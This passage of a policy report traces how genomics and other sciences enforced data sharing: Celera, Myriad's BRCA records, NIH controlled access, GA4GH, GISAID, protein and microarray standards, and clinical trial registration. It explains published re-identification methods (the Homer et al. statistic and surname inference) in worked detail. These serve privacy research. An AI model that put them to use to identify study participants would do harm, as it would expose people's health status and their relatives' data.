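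Merck and the SNP Consortium had both started late, when other firms already had large private collections. A company that is unlikely to own the data can still gain by making sure that nobody does, which Eisenberg suggests is why those behind in sequencing races so often praised the public domain.

### Celera sells early access

Venter launched Celera in 1998, with backing from a maker of sequencing machines, to sequence the human genome faster than the public project. Customers would pay for a database that gave them early access to the sequence, along with software and notes on what the genes did, although the public laboratories were giving away much the same data.

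Celera nevertheless promised to give scientists free access to the raw sequence eventually. According to Eisenberg, it wanted scientific credit, partly because it had to attract good scientists, and nobody could judge its claim to have sequenced the genome without seeing the data. But it also wanted to restrict use of the data because it feared that competitors would repackage and sell them. In March 2000 President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair jointly called for raw human sequence to be "freely available to scientists everywhere", but they attached no sanction for breaking this norm.

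Releasing their data daily put the public laboratories at a disadvantage in this race. Celera could add their data to its own every night, but they could not see Celera's. Some of their scientists were indignant when Celera counted the public sequence towards its claim to have completed the genome.

*Science* published Celera's human genome sequence in February 2001. Journals normally expected authors to deposit new sequences in GenBank, the public database, but *Science* let Celera keep the data on its own website. According to Cook-Deegan and colleagues, subscribers paid for access, non-commercial users could download up to 1 million bases at a time for free, and other access required an agreement with the company. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so each free download covered at most about a three-thousandth of it. That was enough to study a particular gene, but the limit made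 it awkward to analyse the whole genome or check how Celera had assembled it.

Many scientists protested that *Science* had waived its own rule for a company, and the public project sent its paper to *Nature*. The case for the exception was that Celera might otherwise have published nothing, and limited access was better than none. That argument is reasonable for a single paper, but Celera had no grant to lose, so refusing to publish was one of the few sanctions that could work, and only because Celera wanted the credit. By publishing on Celera's terms, *Science* showed the next company that the rule was negotiable. Partly in response, a National Research Council committee issued recommendations in 2003 on authors' duty to share the data behind their papers.

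Celera's database business did not last, because the free public sequence kept improving and the public project completed its reference genome in 2003. In 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions and put its human, mouse and rat sequences into GenBank. The sharing norm deserves little credit for this, because Celera gave the data away only when it could no longer sell them.

### Myriad and the BRCA genes

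Myriad Genetics, a testing company in Salt Lake City, held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The patents let it keep nearly all other American laboratories out of BRCA testing until 2013. After reading a patient's genes, a laboratory must decide whether any unusual variant is dangerous, and for that it needs records from other patients. If a variant appears in twenty families and the relatives who carry it are the ones who get cancer, it is probably harmful, but one woman's record may not be enough to tell. When the laboratory cannot decide, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance", which is little help to someone considering surgery.

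Because Myriad tested most American patients, it accumulated by far the best records. For some years it contributed variants to the Breast Cancer Information Core, a shared database that the NIH hosted, but it stopped in 2004. It had a commercial incentive to stop, because customers were paying for a confident interpretation and the company could keep its records secret indefinitely, even after its patents expired.

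Other laboratories and clinicians tried to rebuild Myriad's collection. The NIH set up ClinVar, a public database where laboratories submit their classifications of variants and the supporting evidence. The Forward reported that cancer clinics, through the Sharing Clinical Reports Project, gathered the BRCA results Myriad had sent them since 2006 and put them into ClinVar. Myriad could hardly prevent this, since the clinics already had the reports. But a report mainly gives a patient's variant and Myriad's classification of it, so the company still held the records from other families that it had used to classify the variant.

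In June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that isolating naturally occurring DNA does not make it patentable, although DNA copies made in a laboratory without the non-coding stretches remained patentable. Competitors began offering BRCA tests almost immediately. The ruling ended most of Myriad's monopoly on testing but did not require the company to share its records. If anything, the records became more valuable, because they were now the main thing competitors lacked.

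Myriad defended its refusal to share data by questioning the quality of shared databases. In GenomeWeb's *Genomic Variant Data Sharing Gains Support* (2018), its chief medical officer, Johnathan Lancaster, cited published research in which laboratories' classifications in one such database disagreed 17% of the time. He said no laboratory should use the information in a clinical decision. The company later published its own comparison, which BioWorld covered in *Myriad study shows discrepancies in Clinvar database for hereditary cancer classification*. The concern is serious because a wrong classification could lead a woman to have healthy organs removed or to miss a cancer, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding data. ClinVar makes disagreements visible by listing different laboratories' classifications together, while outsiders had no way to check Myriad's classifications against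 its evidence. Ambry, a competitor, told The Forward that it combined the databases with its own analysis rather than using them as stand-alone clinical tools.

Myriad has since changed its policy, at least in part. 360Dx's *Myriad Genetics to Submit Hereditary Cancer Risk Variants to ClinVar in 2023* announced the change, and Myriad Genetics (2023) said in September of that year that it was sharing hereditary cancer and prenatal data with ClinVar. ClinVar's page on the company, *Myriad Genetics, Inc*, lists 15,099 submissions, the most recent from April 2024. Some of the figures for cancer genes are below.

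| Gene | Main cancer risk | Submissions from Myriad |
|---|---|---|
| APC | Bowel | 1,549 |
| MSH6 | Bowel and womb | 1,189 |
| PALB2 | Breast | 909 |
| BRCA2 | Breast and ovary | 185 |
| BRCA1 | Breast and ovary | 119 |

Myriad has submitted strikingly few entries for the two genes on which it built its business. For scale, ClinVar Miner's *Variants in gene BRCA1* counts 13,415 variants of that gene in ClinVar from all sources. The counts alone don't show whether Myriad is holding back the data it values most or saw little point in submitting BRCA variants that the clinics' project and other laboratories had already covered.

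The underlying patient records remain with Myriad. *Co-occurring Pathogenic Variants in Patients with Breast Cancer*, a conference poster by Woods, Cummings and Ademuyiwa (2025), drew on a Myriad registry of more than 1.2 million people with cancer, with breast cancer patients' tests going back to 1996. Researchers can query the registry through a browser that Myriad runs, which gives them much more access than they had in 2013, though Myriad still sets the terms.

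### Shared inputs and the product itself

Drug companies paid to make ESTs and SNPs public because these were inputs to their main business and specialist firms were threatening to own them. Celera and Myriad held data back when customers were paying for the data or for answers that depended on them. Sturdy goes further, arguing that the drug companies had no public spirit and acted to protect their influence over the industry. That may not be true of every scientist involved, but defence against rivals explains the SNP Consortium's patent filings and delayed release better than devotion to openness does.

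SmithKline Beecham is the strongest counter-example. Like Merck, it sold drugs and used ESTs as a research tool, but it committed $125 million to keep a collection of them from its competitors. Merck spent less than $10 million to make ESTs available to everyone. In 1999, however, SmithKline Beecham joined the SNP Consortium on the same terms as the other drug companies.

So a company may still withhold a shared input if it thinks it can get exclusive control and a useful head start. SmithKline Beecham had bought a lead in ESTs but had none in SNPs. The testing laboratories that submit to ClinVar are an exception in the other direction, because they share the variant interpretations they sell. Most of them entered BRCA testing with far fewer records than Myriad, and pooling those records was the quickest way to catch up.

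## How did genomics control access once open release proved unsafe?

The Human Genome Project's DNA came from a few anonymous donors, and the laboratories released no medical records with it. Later research linked DNA to health, notably in genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. Cook-Deegan and colleagues describe how daily, unrestricted release had to adapt to such data and to the differing privacy laws of the countries that held them.

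The NIH at first released data from genome-wide association studies in two tiers, according to its *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008). Anyone could download summary figures, such as how often each variant occurred among participants with the disease, but researchers needed a committee's approval to see individual records. Open access to the summary figures relied on a common assumption that averages for a large group could not identify anyone in it.

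### Finding one person in an average

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the assumption was wrong. The paper was mainly about forensics, where an investigator might want to know whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture left by many people. The method requires the person's own DNA profile and the frequency of each variant in both the pooled group and a reference population of similar ancestry.

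At most SNPs, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given version, A. The person's own frequency of A, written Y, is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1. If M is the frequency of A in the pool and Pop is its frequency in the reference population, the method calculates this for each SNP:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. Someone in the pool pulls its frequencies slightly towards their own, so their D values should be positive on average, whereas the values for someone outside it should average about zero.

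Suppose 40% of copies in the reference population are version A, and 99 of the 100 people in the pool together match that population exactly. How the last person changes the pool's share of A depends on how many copies of A they carry.

| Copies of A | Y | M | Distance from reference | Distance from pool | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.406 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
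| 0 | 0 | 0.396 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.004 |

Weighted by how common each row is, D averages about 0.003. The other 99 people would not match the reference population exactly, and chance would typically shift the frequency in a pool of this size by about 0.035, so one SNP can't show whether the person is in the pool. But chance differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out over many SNPs, whereas the person always shifts the pool towards their own DNA. Over 100 independent SNPs like this one, the typical error in the average is 0.0035, still larger than the person's effect. Over 10,000 it is 0.00035. The person's effect is about eight times that, and chance alone would almost never produce a difference so large.

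Homer and colleagues tested the method on laboratory mixtures of DNA from known people. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone present, including people who had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA, with no false positives. In two-person mixtures, the method also flagged close relatives of the people present. Anyone who used the method to find a person among the cases in a disease study would learn that the person had the disease.

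The attacker would already need that person's DNA profile, which NIH (2008) estimated would have to cover at least 10,000 SNPs. Few people outside research could get such a profile at the time. Bruce Weir, a statistician writing in Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009), *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, explained that the method needs many SNPs or a small pool, and that a poorly matched reference population can distort the result. The method might also miss people who were in the study. Weir still thought the numbers justified restricting the data.

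### Four days before publication

David Craig, the paper's senior author, worked with the NIH early on to assess its implications, according to The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*. The agency removed the summary files from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. By 28 August, the NIH knew that the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, had taken down similar files. Getting laboratories to release data quickly had taken years, but a few database operators could withdraw the data in days without anyone else's agreement.

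The NIH was not aware that anyone had used the method against its data. Some scientists complained that the withdrawal was premature and would impede research, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Open Access News (2008). Clabby (2009) reported in *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* that the NIH's genome institute nevertheless kept the restriction.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist, opposed restricting access. He argued that signed forms do not guarantee compliance and that each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. He also argued that restrictions would shut out people from other fields who might have the best ideas. He wanted researchers to stop promising anonymity and instead recruit volunteers who agreed to full disclosure after passing a test to show that they understood it. This is more honest than making a promise nobody can keep, but it limits research to people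 willing to be exposed and also reveals information about their relatives, who share much of their DNA. Martin Bobrow, a Cambridge geneticist, preferred to keep the restrictions for now and make it a clear legal offence to re-identify participants.

A second attack soon showed that individual genomes could sometimes be identified without a DNA sample from the target. Sons usually inherit both a surname and a Y chromosome from their fathers, and hobbyists post both in genealogy databases, so a searcher can use the Y chromosome in an anonymous genome to look up a likely surname. Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, tested two such databases on 911 men whose surnames they knew. They projected that the method would recover the right surname for about 12% of white American men, give a wrong one for 5%, and return no answer for 83%. Combining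 a surname with a birth year and state would typically narrow the search to about 12 men.

Gymrek and colleagues used free online resources to identify nearly 50 people in three Utah families whose members had given DNA for research. Identifying each family took one person three to seven hours. The consent forms had warned of this risk, and the NIH responded by moving the participants' ages out of public view. In *Challenges in Genomic Privacy*, Shariati Samani, Elliot and Brass considered the findings much less clear-cut than the paper's fame suggested. Utah was a favourable place to try this, because many families there are keenly interested in genealogy.

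### How a researcher gets the data, and loses them

Controlled access begins before anyone applies to use the data. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026) describes the current system, in which the institution that submits the data certifies that they are suitable for sharing and lists any limits on their use. If participants agreed only to diabetes research, for example, that limit stays with their data.

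A researcher who wants the data describes the project and names any collaborators and the senior official responsible for computer security. The researcher promises not to sell the data, pass them to unapproved people or try to identify participants. An official with the legal authority to bind the university must also sign. The application then goes to a data access committee of federal employees, who check whether the project fits the limits on how the data may be used. If the data are limited to diabetes research, they should refuse a heart disease project, however good the science is.

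Approval lasts one year. To keep the data longer, the researcher must file a report on publications, patents and any security problems. Otherwise the researcher must close the project and attest to having deleted the data, and the university's official reviews that statement. Users also agree to report violations within 24 hours of discovering them, according to the NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Much of the auditing is self-reporting because the NIH cannot easily see what someone does with a file on a university computer.

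By an early NIH count, the committees had approved 20,272 of 30,374 requests, about two-thirds. Some of the others may have been pending or withdrawn. For one early group of studies, the median wait for approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011.

Researchers complain about delays at many stages besides the committee's decision. The NIH estimates that an application takes the researcher 45 minutes and the university's official 30. But Learned, Durbin and colleagues, who were working on childhood cancer, needed months to find a dataset, get permission, agree to terms, download the files and check their quality before they knew whether they could use it (*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, 2019). Researchers interviewed for *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* tended to try open databases and their collaborators' data first.

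### Thirty-eight violations

By July 2018 the NIH had approved 42,292 requests for data and identified 38 violations, or about one for every 1,100 approvals. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes every case. About a third began with a mistake by the NIH's own staff, committees or software. In one, a bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In several other violations, submitters had included data from people who had not agreed to share it or had withdrawn from the study.

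Seven cases involved users who did research they had not described in their applications or began research before the committee approved it. One user put data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them. None of the 38 entries describes an attempt to identify a participant, which is reassuring, but the list can only include violations that the NIH discovered or someone reported. A researcher who ran a forbidden analysis and never published it would probably go undetected.

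The NIH suspended users in fourteen cases, for periods from one month for emailing unencrypted data to six months for the more serious breaches. None of the listed cases led to a permanent ban. Three of the six-month suspensions were for publishing or presenting results before an embargo ended. A data user who did much the same thing under the Fort Lauderdale agreement risked only disapproval.

*It's all in the timing* analysed about 1,200 publications that used the NIH's data and questioned whether such short suspensions deter anyone. The impact of publications based on a dataset fell by only about 10% a year, so on that measure a six-month suspension reduces the data's value to the user by roughly 5%. But in several cases the NIH also made users destroy the analyses they had already done, which may well have hurt them more than the wait.

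### The summaries become public again

The restriction on summary data had a gap because scientists went on publishing summary results in journals, as NHGRI's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* acknowledges. *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies* found that papers released anything from no SNP results to millions. For some studies, an attacker could therefore have found enough data without using the NIH's databases, while researchers had to apply for files they had once downloaded freely.

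The NIH consulted on changing the rule in late 2017, and in November 2018 it made summary results from most studies public again. It let institutions keep results under controlled access if a study was particularly sensitive, for instance because it covered a small, identifiable population. Homer and colleagues' statistics were still sound, but the NIH had decided that for most studies the benefit of open access outweighed a risk that remained largely theoretical.

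The rules for individual records have become stricter. COGR (2024), an association of research universities, described new requirements for software developers who work with the data, including security training and the 24-hour reporting rule. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the NIH sought comments on a draft policy for all its controlled-access data, and published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, commented that the NIH's repositories were scattered across many institutes and several access systems, and suggested merging some of them.

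### The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health

Applicants face the same problem on a larger scale when they need data from several countries. Jonathan Lawson, a software manager at the Broad Institute, told the institute's *Building bridges* that many institutions "did their own thing" when they introduced controlled access, which led to what he called a "jungle of processes". The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which began in 2013 after a meeting of 50 leaders in genomics and medicine, tries to give these institutions common rules and tools.

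GA4GH's founding policy, the *Framework for responsible sharing of genomic and health-related data*, starts from everyone's right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, set out in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The framework therefore treats unnecessary secrecy as a harm to patients, alongside the harm that a loss of privacy can do. It sets norms, and GA4GH's technical standards are meant to make some of them practical.

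One of these standards, the Data Use Ontology, gives each permitted use of a dataset a code that software can read. If participants allowed only diabetes research, for example, the software can compare an application with that code and flag a mismatch before the committee meets. Another standard, the GA4GH Passport, is a digital record of who a researcher is and which data they may use. After the Homer paper, an international group had proposed a similar idea, a single permit that researchers would lose if they broke the rules.

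GA4GH also promotes federated analysis, in which researchers send their software to a secure database and take away only the results. Rehm, Page and Smith (2021), in *GA4GH*, point out that this keeps data providers from losing control of multiple downloaded copies. Providers then have much less need to trust users' reports about what they did with the files, though someone must still check that the results don't identify anyone.

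GA4GH has almost no power to make anyone use its standards. Its constitution, adopted in March 2023, does not require members to commit to sharing any particular amount of data. The executive committee can remove a member that ignores GA4GH's principles or damages its reputation, but a removed member keeps its data, funding and access to the standards, which are free to everyone. The constitution otherwise relies on incentives, such as publishing lists of organisations that comply.

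The alliance gets its influence from the organisations that help write its standards. Large genomic projects can become "driver projects", which test the standards and guide their development. There were 24 in 2021, and GA4GH expected each to assign at least two full-time staff. Each driver project has one vote on the steering committee. The committee reviews a standard after a panel of experts who did not help write it has done so. A project that has spent staff time on a standard designed for its own needs has a good reason to adopt it.

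An organisation that commits more than $200,000 a year for at least three years becomes a core funder of GA4GH, and the core funders recommend most of the nominees to the board of its non-profit company. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which have both supported GA4GH, could make its standards a condition of their grants, as they did with the Bermuda Principles, but GA4GH could not do so itself.

Adoption is harder to judge than membership. GA4GH has more than 500 member organisations, but none of them has to use any particular GA4GH product. Its best-known standards are file formats for DNA data. GA4GH took over two families of these formats from the 1000 Genomes Project and another from a European institute when they were already widely used, so their popularity is poor evidence of the alliance's influence. File formats are also partly self-enforcing, like internet protocols, because people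 who don't follow them have trouble exchanging data, and privacy rules lack that incentive.

The Data Use Ontology is a better test, since GA4GH developed it. Lawson and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than 200,000 datasets carried its codes. That is substantial uptake for a voluntary standard, although researchers may still wait for a slow committee to approve access to a labelled dataset. GA4GH has since started endorsing outside standards rather than taking them over, beginning with Mondo, a shared vocabulary of more than 20,000 disease categories.

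### GISAID and the power to revoke access

Controlled access can also protect the scientists who contribute data. In the mid-2000s, some countries with outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu were reluctant to share virus sequences openly because foreign scientists might publish on them first, and companies might use them to develop vaccines that those countries could not afford. Indonesia temporarily stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories. A group of scientists proposed GISAID in 2006 to address these concerns, and its database opened in 2008.

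GISAID is free, but users have to register under their real names and accept its terms. They must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the sequences to anyone who hasn't registered. GISAID can suspend users who break these terms. GenBank lets anyone download data anonymously and attaches no such conditions.

These terms appear to have won over contributors who distrusted open databases. Chinese laboratories used GISAID to share early genomes of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and laboratories around the world eventually deposited more than 15 million. Governments had strong reasons to sequence the virus anyway, so the terms don't fully explain the sharing. But when hundreds of scientists called for fully open release in 2021, some researchers in poorer countries defended GISAID because it gave them some protection against being scooped.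 Critics objected that the ban on republishing sequences kept scientists from sharing all the data behind their results, which made their work harder to check.

A dispute in March 2023 raised the question of who oversees GISAID. Chinese scientists had uploaded genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to early Covid-19 cases. An international team found the data and reported that they included traces of raccoon dogs. GISAID accused the team of breaking its terms by reporting findings before the contributors published theirs, and temporarily suspended the team members' access. The team said that it had followed the rules and offered to collaborate. The next month, *Science* reported that other scientists had lost access without a clear explanation, and that outsiders knew little about the organisation's governance.

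Contributors had real interests to protect, and a rule against scooping is worthless without enforcement. But losing access to the main collection of Covid-19 genomes could halt a scientist's work, and users had no independent body to appeal to. The NIH, by contrast, publishes a list of violations in which it explains each penalty and admits its own mistakes, which makes it much easier to judge whether it treats users fairly.

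### What graded access achieved and cost

By 2014, more than 2,200 researchers in 41 countries had used data from 304 studies in the NIH's database and produced over 900 publications, according to NHGRI (2014). Many study participants had never agreed to put their individual records on the open internet, so without controlled access most of these researchers would probably have got no data. Frontier AI developers could share test results in a similar way, giving approved reviewers the details of a dangerous capability and the public a summary.

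Running the NIH system costs the government about $7.5 million a year. It handles about 4,430 access requests a year, or roughly $1,700 per request, although the money also pays for registering and storing new studies. The delays probably matter more than the money, but it is hard to count the projects that researchers abandoned or never proposed because applying seemed too much trouble. The expense and delays may be justified for individual records, but they are harder to justify for the summary data. Researchers had to request that data for ten years before the NIH decided that most of it could be public.

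## Why did reporting rules stick in some sciences and not in others?

The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could insist on rapid release because they paid for nine-tenths of the human sequencing. Few sciences have funders that dominant, but researchers in almost all of them need to publish in respected journals. Reformers therefore asked journals to act as gatekeepers, organisations that can set conditions for getting something people need. They tried this for protein structures, gene-expression data and clinical trials, with quite different results.

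### Protein structures

Crystallographers work out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein and measuring how the X-rays scatter. They use these measurements, known as structure factors, to build a model that gives each atom's coordinates. A journal article may contain only a few pictures of the model. Other scientists need the coordinates to use the model, for example to design a drug, and the structure factors to check it.

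The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a shared archive for these models, opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*. Deposit was voluntary, and by the 1980s many crystallographers wanted to make it a condition of publication. *The data universe of structural biology* describes their campaign, in which Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals and Fred Richards collected almost 200 signatures on a petition. A commission of the International Union of Crystallography debated the details for several years, and the union published fairly mild guidelines in 1989. Crystallographers should deposit their coordinates, but structure factors were optional, and authors could delay the release of their data.

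The union had no way to punish anyone who ignored its guidelines. They mattered because they gave journals an agreed rule to adopt, and over time virtually all journals that publish such structures made deposit compulsory. Funders, including the NIH, set similar conditions. Journals could easily apply their rule because the PDB gives each entry a short code, and an editor only has to check that the paper includes one. From the mid-1990s, journals and crystallographers also pressed for both coordinates and measurements to be released on publication, which removed the two main concessions of 1989.

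Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues (2013) reported in *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted to the PDB in 2011–2013 came with both the model and the experimental data. This figure excludes structures that were published but never deposited, so it is not quite a compliance rate. The PDB had also made the experimental data compulsory in 2008, so an author could hardly complete a submission without it. Still, Joosten and colleagues describe departures from the rule as rare.

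They complained that reviewers cannot check a model against the data if the structure is deposited only after peer review. The PDB's managers agreed. Their reply, *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2013), said that one specialist journal had begun requiring a validation report with each manuscript in 2010. The PDB produces these reports, which flag likely errors in a model. In 2010 its managers also wrote to other key journals asking them to require the reports, but could not make them agree.

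### Gene-expression experiments

A microarray is a chip with thousands of spots of DNA, each matching a particular gene. Scientists wash a sample over the chip, and the brightness of each spot indicates how active that gene was. The results depend heavily on how scientists prepare the samples and process the readings, and by the early 2000s different laboratories' results were hard to compare.

In 2001 a group of scientists called the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society proposed a remedy, the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME). It covers six things: the raw readings, the processed data, the samples, the experimental design, the array itself, and the laboratory and analysis methods. Authors should describe all of these well enough for others to interpret the results unambiguously.

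By 2002 the society had persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require its standard, MIAME, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. The *Nature* journals also required authors to deposit their data in a public repository before submitting a paper, as *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* explains. Some journals adopted only some of these requirements. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would make MIAME mandatory but would be "less strict" about repositories for now. By 2009 most scientific journals required MIAME, according to Brazma (2009) in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*.

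That year Ioannidis and colleagues published *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, which tested whether the rule was working. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 papers that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006, when the *Nature* journals' rule was already in force. They reproduced two in principle and six partially or with discrepancies. They could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were not available. Most of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or of how the authors had processed them.

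Eighteen papers is a small sample, but they came from a leading journal with one of the strictest rules, so papers elsewhere were probably no better. *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* searched the two main repositories in February 2014 for the data behind 48 studies. Eight studies had stored both raw and processed data, three had stored only processed data, and the other 37 (77%) had apparently stored neither. A later review, *MicroRNA biomarkers of type 2 diabetes*, found that 85% of its studies did not report raw microarray readings. The review also used guidelines for other laboratory techniques, so the 85% may overstate the problem.

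Authors could satisfy an editor without giving readers enough information to check the results. Suppose a team claims that a set of genes predicts which of 60 cancer patients will relapse. It uploads its processed data, labels the samples T1 to T60, and writes that it "normalised the data by standard methods". The paper has a repository number, so the editor can record that the data were shared. But readers don't know which patients relapsed or how the team adjusted the readings, so they can't check the claim. To notice this, the editor would have to open the files and attempt the analysis, which is a job for a specialist.

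People still had to judge whether a description was good enough under MIAME, even though it looked like a standard. Reporting rules for protein structures are easier to enforce because software can compare a structural model with the measurements behind it. AI developers could fill in every field of a reporting template and still leave readers in the same position as readers of the cancer paper.

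### Registering clinical trials

If a company tests a drug in five trials and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. Registering every trial at the start makes the missing three visible. It also records what each trial was meant to measure, so researchers can't quietly switch to a more flattering result later. A 1997 US law required registration for trials of drugs for serious diseases, but many of the companies and institutions responsible for trials ignored it. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote that registries contained "only a small proportion of trials".

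The committee is itself a voluntary body, whose members then included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It announced that its 11 member journals would consider only registered trials for publication. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reports that sponsors had to register trials starting after 1 July 2005 by the time they began enrolling patients, and trials already under way by 13 September 2005. The committee exempted studies of toxicity and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug.

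Drug companies and researchers at first resisted registration, fearing it would be a burden and stifle competition, according to Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*. But Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of trials in the main US registry rose 73% around the deadline, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October.

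Companies were also facing a scandal over hidden antidepressant trials, so the journals' rule may not have caused the whole surge before the deadline. But Ganguli reported in *A Question of Quality* that the surge was sharpest at universities. University researchers were under less pressure from the scandal and had a great deal to lose if they could not publish, which suggests that the rule was the main cause.

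The editors timed the requirement well. A sponsor has to register a trial before anyone knows the result. If the trial succeeds, the sponsor will want to publish it in a prominent journal, but by then it is too late to register properly. So even a sponsor that would rather hide its failures has to register all its trials to keep the chance of publishing its successes. Registering also takes little effort. And because the journals acted together, each had less reason to fear losing good papers to a rival with looser rules.

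The rule did less for the quality of the entries. Companies registered 2,670 studies between Zarin and colleagues' two dates. About 640 of these entries (24%) had nothing in the field for the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Other entries were too vague to be much use. The editors had already raised the problem in May, in De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), *Update on Trials Registration*, which has a subtitle about whether a trial is "fully registered".

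Their own journals still published trials with poor registry entries. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* examined trials published in those journals during the first two and a half years of the policy. In more than a third, the last registry entry before publication lacked information on primary or secondary outcomes, or had it in the wrong field. In 17%, the primary outcome had changed substantially since the first entry. Some of these changes may have been justified, but an editor could have found the changes by reading the public record.

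Many trials also went unregistered. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading journals were unregistered. Another study put the share at 39% for trials in MEDLINE, a much broader index of medical journals. Late registration is common too. In a set of 200 trials from *Towards monitoring of global health research*, all completed by 2019, sponsors registered 37% before the start and 38% more than 60 days after it. A late entry still shows that the trial exists, but the researchers may have seen some of the data before stating what they planned to measure.

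### Reporting the results

Registration shows that a trial happened, but not what it found. Journals can't do much about that, because a sponsor that would rather not publish has no reason to fear rejection. The US Congress addressed this gap in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act. The act requires sponsors of many trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of taking the last measurement of the primary outcome.

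For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled most of this, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, checked every trial in the registry in September 2019 and identified 4,209 whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722, late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. Many missed the deadline only narrowly, with a median delay of 59 days past it. But the share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018, and it was lowest for the US government's own trials, at 31.4%.

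Later figures are better, but they cover only whether results appeared at all. FDA officials estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The table converts these to reporting rates and adds an earlier estimate by Anderson and colleagues, which DeVito and colleagues cite.

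| Estimate | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | – | 70.4% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | – | 78.5% |

Anderson and colleagues included some trials that the law did not cover, so the improvement since 2015 is probably smaller than it looks. Europe has a similar law, but Pkhakadze (2026) reported in *Key Finding* in November that sponsors there posted only 48% of results within the legal time limit, and that the European Medicines Agency was planning new enforcement measures.

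American law allows severe penalties. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives the maximum fine as $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million over a year. In practice, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The fines column in the table of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page was still empty in July 2026. A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), had petitioned the agency to impose fines. The FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

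TranspariMED, which also campaigns for fuller reporting, blames the drafting of the law, because FDA staff must search each trial's files to establish whether the law applies. In March 2026 the agency tried an approach that took less work and emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED thinks most of the institutions had never before heard from the FDA about their duty to report, which Congress created almost nineteen years earlier. The agency has since sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

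FDA commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of hiding unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in the field, mostly see missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. DeVito and colleagues' data give more support to the lawyers. Sponsors with the most trials were far more likely to report than those with the fewest, and companies did better than universities and government agencies, which have no share price to protect. Makary's accusation fits overdue trials better, because once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely to stay missing than anyone else's.

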